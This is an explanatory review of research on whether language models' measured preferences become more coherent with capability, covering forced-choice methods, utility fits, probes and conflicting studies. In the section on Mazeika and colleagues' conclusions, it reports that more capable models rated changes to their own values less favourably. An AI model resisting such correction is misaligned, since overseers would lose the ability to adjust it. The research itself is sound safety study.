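# Whether Measured Preference Coherence in Language Models Rises with General Capability

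## What preference coherence is and how it is measured in a language model

Preference coherence is the degree to which a model's choices fit a single consistent ranking. Since 2025, several research groups have asked language models to make long series of choices between two options (a kayak or a horse, a national carbon tax or a cure for one sick child) and checked whether one ranking of the options accounts for the answers. The groups disagree about whether coherence rises with general capability, meaning performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

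The disagreement matters because, if capable systems come to hold one consistent set of preferences, their conduct in one setting predicts their aims in others, including untested ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) connects this predictability with trust, arguing that nobody can rely on an agent whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in the next, even if each choice looks reasonable on its own. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which much later work either copies or responds to, focuses on risk. It treats coherent preferences as evidence that a system has acquired values its developers never chose.

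### The prediction and an objection to it

The expectation that capable systems will be coherent is older than the current models. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues for coherence using the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom at no charge, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. This is a dominated strategy, because another course (here, keeping the slice) does strictly better. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, examines trades of this kind as a way to show that circular preferences are irrational. Some writers on AI risk go further and forecast that a sufficiently advanced system will not throw away things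 it values, so it will act as if it were maximising a single utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which these writers often cite, assumes that the agent can compare any two options. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still avoid the loss if it knows which trades are coming and never takes an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley's objection leaves the case against circular preferences mostly intact, but it removes the reason to expect that an advanced system will have a settled preference between every two things.

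### Preferences, rankings and utility

In this literature, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another. Saying that a model has a preference does not imply that it feels anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) adopt this behavioural definition in *AI Revealed Preferences* to avoid debates about consciousness.

Completeness means that for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. A preference cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A, violates transitivity. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, set out the standard result that when both conditions hold over a finite list of options, the options fall into a single ranking and a utility function exists. A utility function assigns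 a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 5 and 0. The pizza eater's preferences form a cycle, so they have no utility function, since the number for onions would have to be higher than itself.

Completeness is the harder of the two conditions to observe. A chooser who does not prefer either of two options may be indifferent, or may have what philosophers call a preferential gap. Thornley distinguishes these by improving one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may well stay torn when a dollar is added to the egg. Language model studies mostly rely on forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options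 and cannot give a neutral answer. A single forced choice cannot reveal a gap, because the model must pick an option whether or not it has a preference. These studies therefore usually report decisiveness, a different property, as completeness.

In one sense, any behaviour is coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that for every history of actions, some utility function ranks that exact history highest. The pizza eater, for example, may like swapping slices. A researcher therefore has to decide what counts as the same option on two occasions before calling a set of choices incoherent. The experiments stipulate that an option is a short written description, and that it remains the same option whatever other options are shown with it.

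### From forced choices to a fitted ranking

The usual procedure, laid out by Mazeika and colleagues, starts with a list of outcomes. They used 500, each a single sentence about the state of the world. The outcomes include "You receive a kayak", a ten percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike. The procedure then presents a model with two outcomes, labelled A and B, asks which state of the world it would prefer, and instructs it to reply with only the letter.

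A single reply is weak evidence of a model's preference, because language models generate text partly at random and many show position bias, a tendency to pick the option in a certain place or with a certain label regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask each question ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask ten more times. Pooling the answers from both orders is called order averaging. If the model picks the horse over the kayak in 17 of the 20 replies, the pooled probability is 0.85. If it replies "A" all 20 times, it has picked each outcome ten times, so the pooled probability is 0.5, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

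A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and 20 replies on each would take about 2.5 million queries per model, so the researchers query only a sample. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often and fit a provisional ranking. They then choose pairs whose outcomes have had few comparisons and have similar scores, because another answer is most informative when the scores are close. They query those pairs, refit the ranking and repeat.

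The fitting step uses a random utility model, a statistical model that explains noisy choices by one score per option plus random error. In the Thurstonian version, each outcome's utility is a draw from a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the chooser takes whichever outcome draws higher. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

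where $\Phi$ converts a distance, in standard deviations, into the share of a bell curve lying below it. Say the horse has a mean of 1.2 and the kayak a mean of 0.4, each with a variance of 0.32. The means differ by 0.8. The variances add up to 0.64, whose square root is also 0.8, so the fraction equals 1 and $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84. The fitted model expects the horse to win roughly 84 times in 100. With means only 0.2 apart, the figure would be 60. Fitting consists of searching for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed probabilities.

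The Bradley-Terry model does the same job with a different curve and no separate variances. Each option gets one score $\theta$, and

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{\theta_x}}{e^{\theta_x} + e^{\theta_y}}$$

A gap of 1 between two scores gives a probability of 0.73, and a gap of about 1.67 gives 0.84. Wang and colleagues use this version with an extra term that accounts for position bias, and convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a 200-point lead wins about 76 percent of the time and a 600-point lead about 97 percent.

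Either model will produce a ranking from any data, even coin tosses. The last step is therefore to check whether the ranking predicts the choices on pairs that the researchers left out of the fit.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests directly for a fixed order of seven moral principles instead of fitting scores. It asks models which of two moral violations is worse. To pass, a model's choices must agree with the order with a minimum probability, which is one half in the most lenient version, the weak utility model. A model that favored the higher-ranked principle 51 percent of the time on every pair would pass this version. Passing it shows that the choices are compatible with one order but gives almost no information about how consistently the model follows it.

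All of these questions can be asked with or without consequences. A stated preference is what a model says it would prefer when nothing follows from the answer. The kayak questions are of this kind, since the model doesn't receive a kayak. A revealed preference is what a model chooses when it must then act on the choice. Wang and colleagues had models pick one of two tasks and start on it in the same reply, with tasks ranging from alphabetical sorting to samples of professional work. Gu, Wang and Han had earlier told models that they controlled a runaway trolley and called the resulting choices revealed, but Wang and colleagues reject that label because the trolley was hypothetical. In their own experiment, the only consequence of a bad choice is having to do the task, which is modest but real within the conversation. People's stated and revealed preferences often diverge, and there is no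 obvious reason to assume that a model's will agree.

### Scoring coherence

Three scores recur across the studies: the probability of a cycle, the strength of preference and held-out accuracy.

To estimate the probability of a cycle, a researcher takes three options and checks whether the choices on the three pairs they form run in a circle. The result needs a baseline, which comes from counting the possible patterns of choices. Each of the three pairs has two possible answers, so there are eight patterns.

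| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | A, B, C |
| A | C | A | A, C, B |
| B | B | A | B, A, C |
| B | B | C | B, C, A |
| A | C | C | C, A, B |
| B | C | C | C, B, A |
| A | B | C | none (cycle) |
| B | C | A | none (cycle) |

A model answering at random produces each of the eight patterns equally often. Two of the eight are cycles, so random answers are cyclic in a quarter of triads and transitive in the other 75 percent. By comparison, Mazeika and colleagues found a cycle rate below 1 percent for their largest models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested models on choices between investment portfolios and reports transitivity between 0.957, for the small open model Qwen 3 (8B), and 1.000, for OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 (70B). These scores are high even compared with the 0.75 expected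 by chance. The same study found that models violated another standard condition, that a preference between two options should not depend on which other options are available. Tests that show only two options at a time cannot detect this violation.

Cycles can come from noise as well as from muddled preferences, and the Thurstonian formula can be used to estimate how many noise would produce. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4 and the variances used above. Their order is fixed, and each outcome is chosen over the next one down 84 percent of the time. If a researcher asks about each pair once and the answers are independent, about 4 percent of such triads will still contain a cycle. If the means are only 0.2 apart, the order is the same but the rate rises to 22 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from random answers. So when a stronger model produces fewer cycles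 than a weaker one, its preferences may be better ordered, or its answers may follow an existing order more consistently. Asking about each pair repeatedly helps to distinguish these explanations. When the preferred outcome is chosen 84 percent of the time, the majority of 20 replies almost always matches the underlying order, so any cycles that remain after pooling the replies probably come from something other than random error.

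Strength of preference measures how firmly a model favors one option over the other in each pair. Wang and colleagues calculate it as the average distance of the fitted probabilities from 0.5 across all pairs. The score runs from 0, for a model that is indifferent on every pair, to 0.5, for one that is certain on every pair; a pair at 0.84 contributes 0.34. They remove position bias from the fitted probabilities but count cycles in the raw answers, which still contain it. In their experiment with Quora questions, they checked 2,400 triads per model for cycles. Mazeika and colleagues use a similar average as a proxy for completeness. They concede that it cannot show by itself whether decisive answers are coherent or arranged at random, and a model that is certain about every pair can still have cyclic preferences.

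Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs not used in fitting for which the fitted ranking correctly predicts the model's preference. Guessing gives 50 percent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) applied the Thurstonian procedure to seven recent models and four sets of outcomes. Three sets described lives saved, varying by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth consisted of government policies. All 28 fits cleared the 85 percent threshold set for continuing the experiment, with a mean accuracy of 94.4 percent and a minimum of 88.9 percent. A single ranking therefore summarizes these models' answers about these outcomes well. Zhou and Ackerman add that such a ranking does not establish that a model is motivated to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

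High held-out accuracy also shows only that the model can predict new pairings of outcomes it has seen in other comparisons, since it needs those comparisons to score each outcome. Ajayi and colleagues borrow a complaint from philosophy, that representations of this sort "come cheap", and argue that the real test is whether preferences carry over to new cases. As an extreme example, a system that always picked the longer sentence would make no cycles, show maximum strength and reach perfect held-out accuracy (leaving aside ties in length), but its ranking would reveal nothing about its values.

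### Scoring capability

The simplest measure of general capability is parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model. Developers of open models usually give it in the name; Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has eight billion parameters. Parameter count works tolerably within a family of models built in the same way, but it is misleading across families and generations. In the ratings that Wang and colleagues use, Qwen3.5 27B scores 37, while the older Llama 3.3 70B scores 14 despite having more than twice as many parameters. Many commercial developers do not publish parameter counts.

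Mazeika and colleagues plotted most of their results against MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. MMLU worked for their 23 models because the models' abilities varied widely. By 2026, many models scored too close to the top for the test to separate them, so Wang and colleagues instead used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a capability index that combines benchmark results into a single score of general ability. Their 20 models score from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

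A capability index depends on which abilities its creators choose to include. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with six alternatives, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (another composite), a test of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, and release date. The rank correlation between their index and these alternatives, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the models, ranged from 0.75 for the votes to 0.97 for GPQA Diamond. The rankings are broadly similar but differ on individual models. Some alternatives also lacked data for several models. Epoch's index covered only 16 of the 20, and the GPQA results covered 15.

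Many recent models can either reason in writing before they answer or skip that step, and the same model can earn different capability scores in these two modes. Wang and colleagues used each model's index score for the mode they had tested. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within one model and compared sizes within one family, so they could look at reasoning and size separately.

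Most claims that coherence rises with capability rest on a correlation across models. Each model is one point, plotted by its capability score and its cycle rate, strength or accuracy. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the points lie exactly on a line, and 0 means no linear trend. A cycle is a failure of coherence, so a negative correlation between capability and cycle rate supports the claim, as does a positive one for strength or accuracy. With around 20 models in a study, a few unusual ones at either end can change the correlation considerably.

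## The view that coherence rises with capability

The evidence that coherence rises with capability comes mainly from two studies. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, reported this pattern in the preferences models state among hypothetical outcomes. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a similar pattern in choices between tasks that the model then had to start. The two groups share no authors and used different questions, and only two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) appear in both studies.

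Mazeika and colleagues report that language models' answers about kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroids fit on one scale, and that the fit improves as models get better at exams. Unrelated biases would give little reason to expect either result, and they infer that larger models have values in the decision theorist's sense. They wanted to overturn what they regard as the usual view, that a model is a passive tool whose preferences are random or meaningless and whose slanted answers come from slanted training data.

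### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

According to the study's main text, it covered 23 models, 18 with downloadable weights and 5 proprietary. The appendix to the NeurIPS conference version lists 33 models for most of the experiments, so the number of data points behind any one correlation is uncertain. The models range from Qwen2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Llama 3.1 405B and commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All date from 2024 or earlier.

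For each model, Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 replies on each of 8,965 pairs, about 7 percent of all possible pairs. They fitted 1,000 parameters to these replies, a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes. They also ran the procedure on a simulated model that replies "A" or "B" at random, which gives a floor for each score.

| Score | Correlation with MMLU | GPT-4o | Random replies |
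|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.873 | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Cycle probability (log scale) | −0.787 | about 2.5% | about 33% |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.756 | 92.0% | 50.3% |

Average confidence is the share of replies that choose the more popular outcome in each pair, averaged over pairs. Random replies would average 58.7 percent rather than 50, because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly and the more common side gets nearly 12 on average. GPT-4o chose the more popular outcome in about 18 of 20 replies. Across the whole set of models, average confidence correlated strongly with MMLU score (0.873).

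Mazeika and colleagues write that the cycle rate drops below 1 percent in the largest models, but the value they give for GPT-4o, −1.61 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, is about 2.5 percent. Their value for random replies is 33 percent, whereas counting the eight possible patterns would give 25 percent. Their score is therefore probably not a plain count of cyclic triads, and its absolute level is hard to compare with other studies. The rate for random replies is still more than ten times the rate for GPT-4o.

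Held-out accuracy is the most important evidence in the argument, because a model can choose decisively between options without ranking them consistently. A single list of 500 scores predicts 92 percent of GPT-4o's majority choices on held-out comparisons.

These three trends are less independent than they look, though. The accuracy test counts a prediction as correct when it matches the outcome that got the majority of replies. A model could have perfectly ordered preferences but hold them so weakly that it picks the higher-ranked outcome only 55 percent of the time. With 20 replies per pair, that outcome would win the majority in about 67 percent of pairs (counting ties as half), so even a flawless ranking would score no higher. If a model becomes more decisive, its accuracy will rise and it will show fewer cycles, even if the order of its preferences stays the same. Some of the rise in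 fit must come from this, but the correlations alone don't show how much.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that larger and more capable models also gave more coherent answers on a different topic. The research group overlaps with the original one. As Williams (2026) describes the method in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers put two conversation transcripts into a model's context, formatted as though the model had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it happier or less sad. They collected these comparisons from 56 models and fitted Thurstonian utilities to them.

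The same researchers also asked models to rate single conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities from the paired comparisons, and the agreement was closer in more capable models. This supports the view that coherence rises with capability, because getting better at A-or-B questions should not by itself bring a model's ratings into line with its choices. However, the correlation is moderate, and Williams argues that the method can't distinguish a pleasant or unpleasant state from a judgment about which conversation went better, or from a role the model is playing.

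The size of the trend also depends on how hard the options are to compare. On the investment choices in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, most models had near-perfect completeness, and even the least transitive one rarely produced a cycle. When small models already score near the maximum, more capable models can't score much higher. The outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study have no common unit such as money, so there is more room for a trend to appear.

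### Utilities in the activations

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the networks as well as in the models' replies. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, whose weights researchers adjust to predict something of interest. Mazeika and colleagues gave the model one outcome at a time, recorded the activations, and trained one probe to predict the mean of the outcome's utility and another to predict the variance of that utility. They then put the probes' outputs into the Thurstonian formula and checked how often it predicted the model's choices.

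A probe is more constrained than the ordinary fit, which can give each of the 500 outcomes whatever score works best. The probe has to compute every score from the activations with a single set of weights, so it can succeed only if the network already arranges outcomes along something like a line from worse to better. The probe is also applied to each outcome alone, so anything it detects is present before the model has another outcome to compare.

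The probes did little better than chance in Llama 3.2 1B. They were more accurate in Llama 3.1 8B and more accurate still in Llama 3.3 70B, where they came close to the accuracy of the ordinary fit to the choices themselves. Probes on deeper layers also had smaller errors than probes on early ones. Williams reports that Ren and colleagues later repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, and that their probes predicted 82.9 percent of preferences, compared with 84.6 percent for the ordinary fit.

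Mazeika and colleagues take the probe results as direct evidence that larger models represent utility internally. The results do count against the idea that the ranking is a statistical artifact of the fitting step, because the researchers can recover it by a different method. They are weaker evidence that the model uses this quantity when it chooses, because a probe detects information in a network whether or not the network uses it for the choice. A model also needs this information to predict human writing. It has to register that people welcome a fall in poverty and dread an asteroid strike, and larger models do this better. The probe results are therefore consistent with a model that has acquired values of its own or one that has learned what people value and answers accordingly.

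### Risk, means to an end, and delay

A single ranking is a fairly weak requirement. The agents in arguments about advanced AI also weigh risks and act to get what they want. Mazeika and colleagues designed further tests of whether larger models do the same.

One of these tests concerns lotteries, options that lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. An expected utility maximizer values a lottery $L$ at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

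$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i \, U(o_i)$$

Suppose a model's choices give \$100 a utility of 0.9 and \$0 a utility of −0.5. A lottery with a 50 percent chance of each should then have a utility of 0.2. The researchers also present the lottery itself as an option and estimate its utility from the model's choices. If that estimate is 0.6, the error is 0.4. The researchers average these errors over many lotteries.

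Any numbers in the right order can represent a ranking, but the expected utility formula works only if the gaps between the numbers are meaningful. In the Thurstonian fit, the gaps come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, and the fitting procedure doesn't force them to match how the model treats risk. The formula's average error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.874.

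Mazeika and colleagues also tested implicit lotteries, in which the question gives no probabilities, because a capable model could read "50%" in a question and do the arithmetic. One example is "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028." Its utility should be close to the average utility of the individual candidates' victories, weighted by each candidate's chances, which the model has to estimate. The correlation was −0.676, weaker than for lotteries with stated probabilities but in the same direction. The best models follow the expected utility rule closely but not exactly, with errors of around 0.2 to 0.3 in both plots, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3.

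The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each a two-step Markov process (a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next) with two starting states and two end states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he does, he has a 70 percent chance of being promoted and a 30 percent chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20 and 80 percent.

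If a model cares about Bob's effort only for what it leads to, the utility of each starting state $s$ should follow from rewards $R$ attached to the two end states:

$$V(s) = p_s R_{\text{promoted}} + (1 - p_s) R_{\text{leaves}}$$

With a reward of 1 for promotion and −1 for leaving, working hard is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The researchers find the rewards that best reproduce the model's utilities for all four states, and call the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss. A good fit is not guaranteed, because two rewards must account for four utilities.

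The loss fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.556, noticeably weaker than in the lottery result. As a control, the researchers swapped the realistic probabilities for implausible ones, so that working hard made promotion less likely. More capable models then no longer had lower losses (the correlation was 0.134). This is a clearer difference than the size of the losses, which covered similar ranges in the two plots, roughly 0.1 to 0.6 with realistic probabilities and 0.15 to 0.5 without, although the researchers describe the control losses as much higher.

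The control shows that the good fit depends on the probabilities used, but it doesn't settle why capable models rate hard work above idleness. A model might do so because hard work leads to promotion, or because it values hard work for its own sake and also values promotion. Either would give a low loss under realistic probabilities and a higher loss under reversed ones. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the result points to emerging goal-directed planning. That seems to go further than the test supports, since the test involves no planning.

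Their work on delay complicates this view more than they acknowledge. They offered models \$1,000 now or a different sum later, with delays from 1 to 60 months and sums from half to 30 times as large. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as \$1,000 now, then tested how well two curves fitted these estimates. Under exponential discounting, each extra month reduces the value of money by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls quickly at first and more slowly later, for example as $1/(1 + kn)$ after $n$ months. The hyperbolic curve's error tended to be lower in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.576), while the exponential curve's error did not (0.093). They left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

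Mazeika and colleagues stress that people also discount hyperbolically and that the curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting is a standard example of preferences that change as time passes. With $k$ at 0.1 per month, a chooser offered \$1,000 now or \$1,500 in six months values the later sum at 1,500 / 1.6, or about \$940, and takes the \$1,000. If both dates are pushed back a year, the \$1,000 is worth about \$455 and the \$1,500 about \$536, so the chooser plans to wait, but will switch to the \$1,000 when the year is up. An exponential discounter never reverses its choice this way. The experiment always included an immediate payment, so it did not test for such reversals. If the fitted curve also holds when both payments are delayed, the more capable models are getting closer to a human pattern that is incoherent over time, even as their answers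 on any one occasion become more orderly.

### Open-ended answers and agreement between models

All of these utilities come from forced choices with one-letter replies. To see whether they also predict answers in other formats, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston the model would save from a fire. They then checked whether the model's answer was its highest-utility option.

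The share of matches rose with MMLU score, at a correlation of 0.873. It was 36.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and passed 60 percent in the largest models. The test is strict when there are many options, because naming the second-best painting counts as a failure. With more than a few options, 60 percent is well above chance, although the largest models still named something other than their measured favorite in up to 40 percent of cases. The test extends the result to a new format, but the answers are still stated preferences about hypothetical choices.

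The strongest relationship in the study is between capability and agreement among models. Mazeika and colleagues represented each model's 500 utilities as a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity was higher among more capable models, including models from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the utilities varied within the group. This variation fell as MMLU score rose, with a correlation of −0.976. They call the pattern utility convergence.

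They hypothesize that the utilities of large models converge because the models learn from much the same text, but they did not test this. The hypothesis brings back the "biased training data" account that they set out to replace. They accept that convergence could be called a training data bias, but argue that it matters more than an ordinary bias because utilities have much more structure and can guide choices across many situations. On this view, where the values came from is a separate question from whether the model has them.

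Part of the convergence comes from a reduction in noise. Erratic answers add noise to a model's utilities, and the noise in one model is unrelated to the noise in another. If two models have identical underlying rankings but half of the variation in each one's scores is noise, their scores will correlate at only 0.5. As answers become steadier, measured agreement rises even if the underlying preferences stay the same. Lottery errors also shrink as answers become steadier, because noisy scores for a lottery and for its outcomes will rarely match.

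In later data from Wang and colleagues, weaker models tended to agree more with other weak models on occupational tasks, and stronger models with other strong ones. If weak models had the same preferences as strong ones with noise added, they would agree with strong models more than with each other. So both what models prefer and how steadily they prefer it may change with capability. Models also agreed more about categories of questions than about sectors of work, with median rank correlations between pairs of models of 0.79 and 0.53 respectively. Some pairs had almost no agreement about sectors of work.

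### What Mazeika and colleagues conclude

Mazeika and colleagues conclude, with little hedging, that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". They mean that a model's choices come from one underlying structure, that this structure becomes stronger with scale, and that capable models increasingly behave like expected utility maximizers. They add that utilities may not capture all of morality. An absolute prohibition, for instance, fits into a utility function only if some outcomes get infinite values. They also note that utilities from two models are not perfectly comparable, because each model may assume a different starting point. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for example, might assign a low utility to news of a cure.

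The researchers care about coherence because it bears on risk. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to aim for). Safety work has mostly tracked capabilities. If propensities also become more organized as systems improve, future systems may pursue their aims more consistently, and it becomes important to know what those aims are. Some of the values the researchers measured are unwelcome, including different weights for human lives by nationality, though these results depend on how they posed the questions.

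Mazeika and colleagues tested how models rate changes to their own preferences, which bears directly on whether people can control AI systems. For each pair of outcomes, they wrote another outcome in which the model's preference between the two flips in the future, and measured how the model rated that flip. In more capable models, the rating fell more steeply as the original preference got stronger. Their corrigibility score is high when a model doesn't mind large changes to its values, and its correlation with MMLU was −0.64. They caution that this does not show current models resisting modification. More reassuringly, the utilities of more capable models were less favorable to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, with a correlation of −0.636.

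As a remedy, they propose changing the utilities themselves, whereas most training methods aim at acceptable outputs. To demonstrate this, they simulated a citizens' assembly with another language model and trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the assembly's preferences. Llama's agreement with the assembly on questions left out of training rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. This gives some support to the idea that preferences form a connected system, since the training carried over to new questions. Two passes of fairly ordinary training over about 10,000 questions were also enough to replace a good part of the model's preference ranking, at least in a small model.

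### Choices that the model has to carry out

Mazeika and colleagues measured only hypothetical choices. A model would do well on their tests if it could recite what a thoughtful person would prefer, and more capable models are better at this. Wang and colleagues tried to address this problem by making the model's choice determine what it did next. They tested 20 models from 10 providers in three experiments.

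The largest experiment used 180 real questions from Quora, 20 from each of nine categories such as concept explanation, troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. The researchers added 20 "leisure" questions by letting models choose what to write about and then devising questions that would prompt similar writing. Each trial presented two questions from different categories. The model had to give its choice on the first line and then answer that question. The ten categories can be paired in 45 ways, with 20 trials for each, so every model faced 900 pairs of questions.

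The second experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations in nine economic sectors. The researchers kept 20 tasks from each sector, which gave 720 pairs. Here the model had to begin work on the task it picked. To save money, the researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), but the models could not know this when they chose.

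Wang and colleagues compare their design with incentive-compatible experiments in economics, in which participants do best by choosing what they really want. For example, someone who will take home the mug she picks has a reason to pick the one she likes. It is an open question whether a model has anything comparable at stake, and their design can't settle it. The design does weaken the worry that models are just reciting common opinion. A model can choose curing a child over owning a kayak because it has learned that most people think the cure matters more, but there is no agreed answer to whether an assistant should prefer explaining a concept to recommending a product.

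The models nevertheless had strong and fairly similar preferences. Nearly all ranked leisure questions first, often by hundreds of Elo points, followed by concept explanation and troubleshooting. All 20 rated ethical judgments and recommendations low. Among the work tasks, those from professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and those from real estate lowest. Wang and colleagues see no obvious reason why developers would have trained models to dislike real estate.

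Coherence rose with capability here too. On the Quora questions, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had a correlation of −0.67 with the cycle rate (on a log scale) and 0.51 with strength of preference. On the work tasks, its correlation with strength of preference was 0.55. The researchers repeated the calculation with other measures of capability, three of which appear below.

| Score | Intelligence Index (20 models) | Chatbot votes (20) | Epoch index (16) | GPQA Diamond (15) |
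|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate, Quora | −0.67 | −0.70 | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Strength, Quora | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Strength, work tasks | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

For their headline figures, Wang and colleagues used the index that gives the lowest correlation in every row, so they did not get their result by picking a favorable measure. The last two columns cover fewer models, which may account for some of the difference.

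With only 20 models, the size of the trend is uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure for these models. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about −0.86 to −0.32 for the cycle rate and from 0.09 to 0.78 for strength on the Quora questions. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are independent and several come from the same developers.

The correlations are also weaker than those of Mazeika and colleagues, which were −0.787 for cycles and 0.873 for decisiveness. One likely reason is the choice of models. Of the 21 models that Mazeika and colleagues rank by MMLU score, eight score below Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the later study. These eight include Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the two smallest in the earlier study, and they may have raised the earlier correlations. Wang and colleagues still find a trend without them, and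 among models as recent as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably their most valuable addition to the case, because it suggests that the earlier result was not just a contrast between models that can follow the question and models that can't.

A second reason is noise. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues did not average over the order of the options when counting cycles, so some of the cycles must come from chance or position bias. The trend also weakens without the models with the strongest position bias. Wang and colleagues defend the full figures by arguing that a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for measuring how predictably a model behaves, but less so for determining whether it has a settled underlying ranking.

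The remaining experiment examined one preference in detail. Each trial offered a model two versions of the same job, one exactly twice as long as the other, and the model had to complete the version it chose. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. The researchers measured how much more often a model chose the short version when the job was tedious than when it was creative, at matched lengths of output. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this gap correlated with capability at 0.83. Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance with so few models ($p = 0.10$).

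Tedium aversion illustrates this view. Customers pay for models to do dull work, so developers have a strong reason to train against a dislike of it, yet the dislike appears to grow as models improve. Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent, meaning that the goals of training don't explain them. They could not test where these preferences come from because they had no access to base models, the versions that precede training to act as assistants. Their results therefore leave open whether more capable models are more coherent because they learn more from text or because developers give their best systems longer and more careful training afterwards.

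## The view that a stricter test shows no rise

In June 2026, Ajayi and colleagues challenged the link between coherence and capability with a stricter test. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote slightly better and slightly worse versions of each, and checked whether models chose the better versions more often. Every model they tested regularly failed this check, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The contradictions look real, although the scoring rule exaggerates some and misses others. The evidence about model size is much weaker than the evidence for the contradictions.

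### New versions of old outcomes

They first argue that a researcher can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices, so a good fit is weak evidence that the chooser has values. They cite a philosophy article, *Duty and knowledge* (Isaacs, 2014), in support.

Taken literally, the point is too strong, because no utility function fits the pizza eater's cycle while the options stay the same. Fits can fail for language models too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for an item. If such judgments are consistent, \$20 should compensate someone who would pay \$50 for one item and \$30 for another for swapping the first for the second. They concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' answers. Mazeika and colleagues' good fits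 are also not trivial, because they tested their rankings on held-out choices, where rankings fitted to random answers did no better than guessing.

The argument is stronger against the way researchers assemble the data. For example, *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five models on moral choices in 12 versions, which combined six levels of severity with two presentation orders. Averaging each model's answers over all 12 versions gave four of the five models a consistent ranking of moral principles. These averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from the separate versions, so the averaging had created them.

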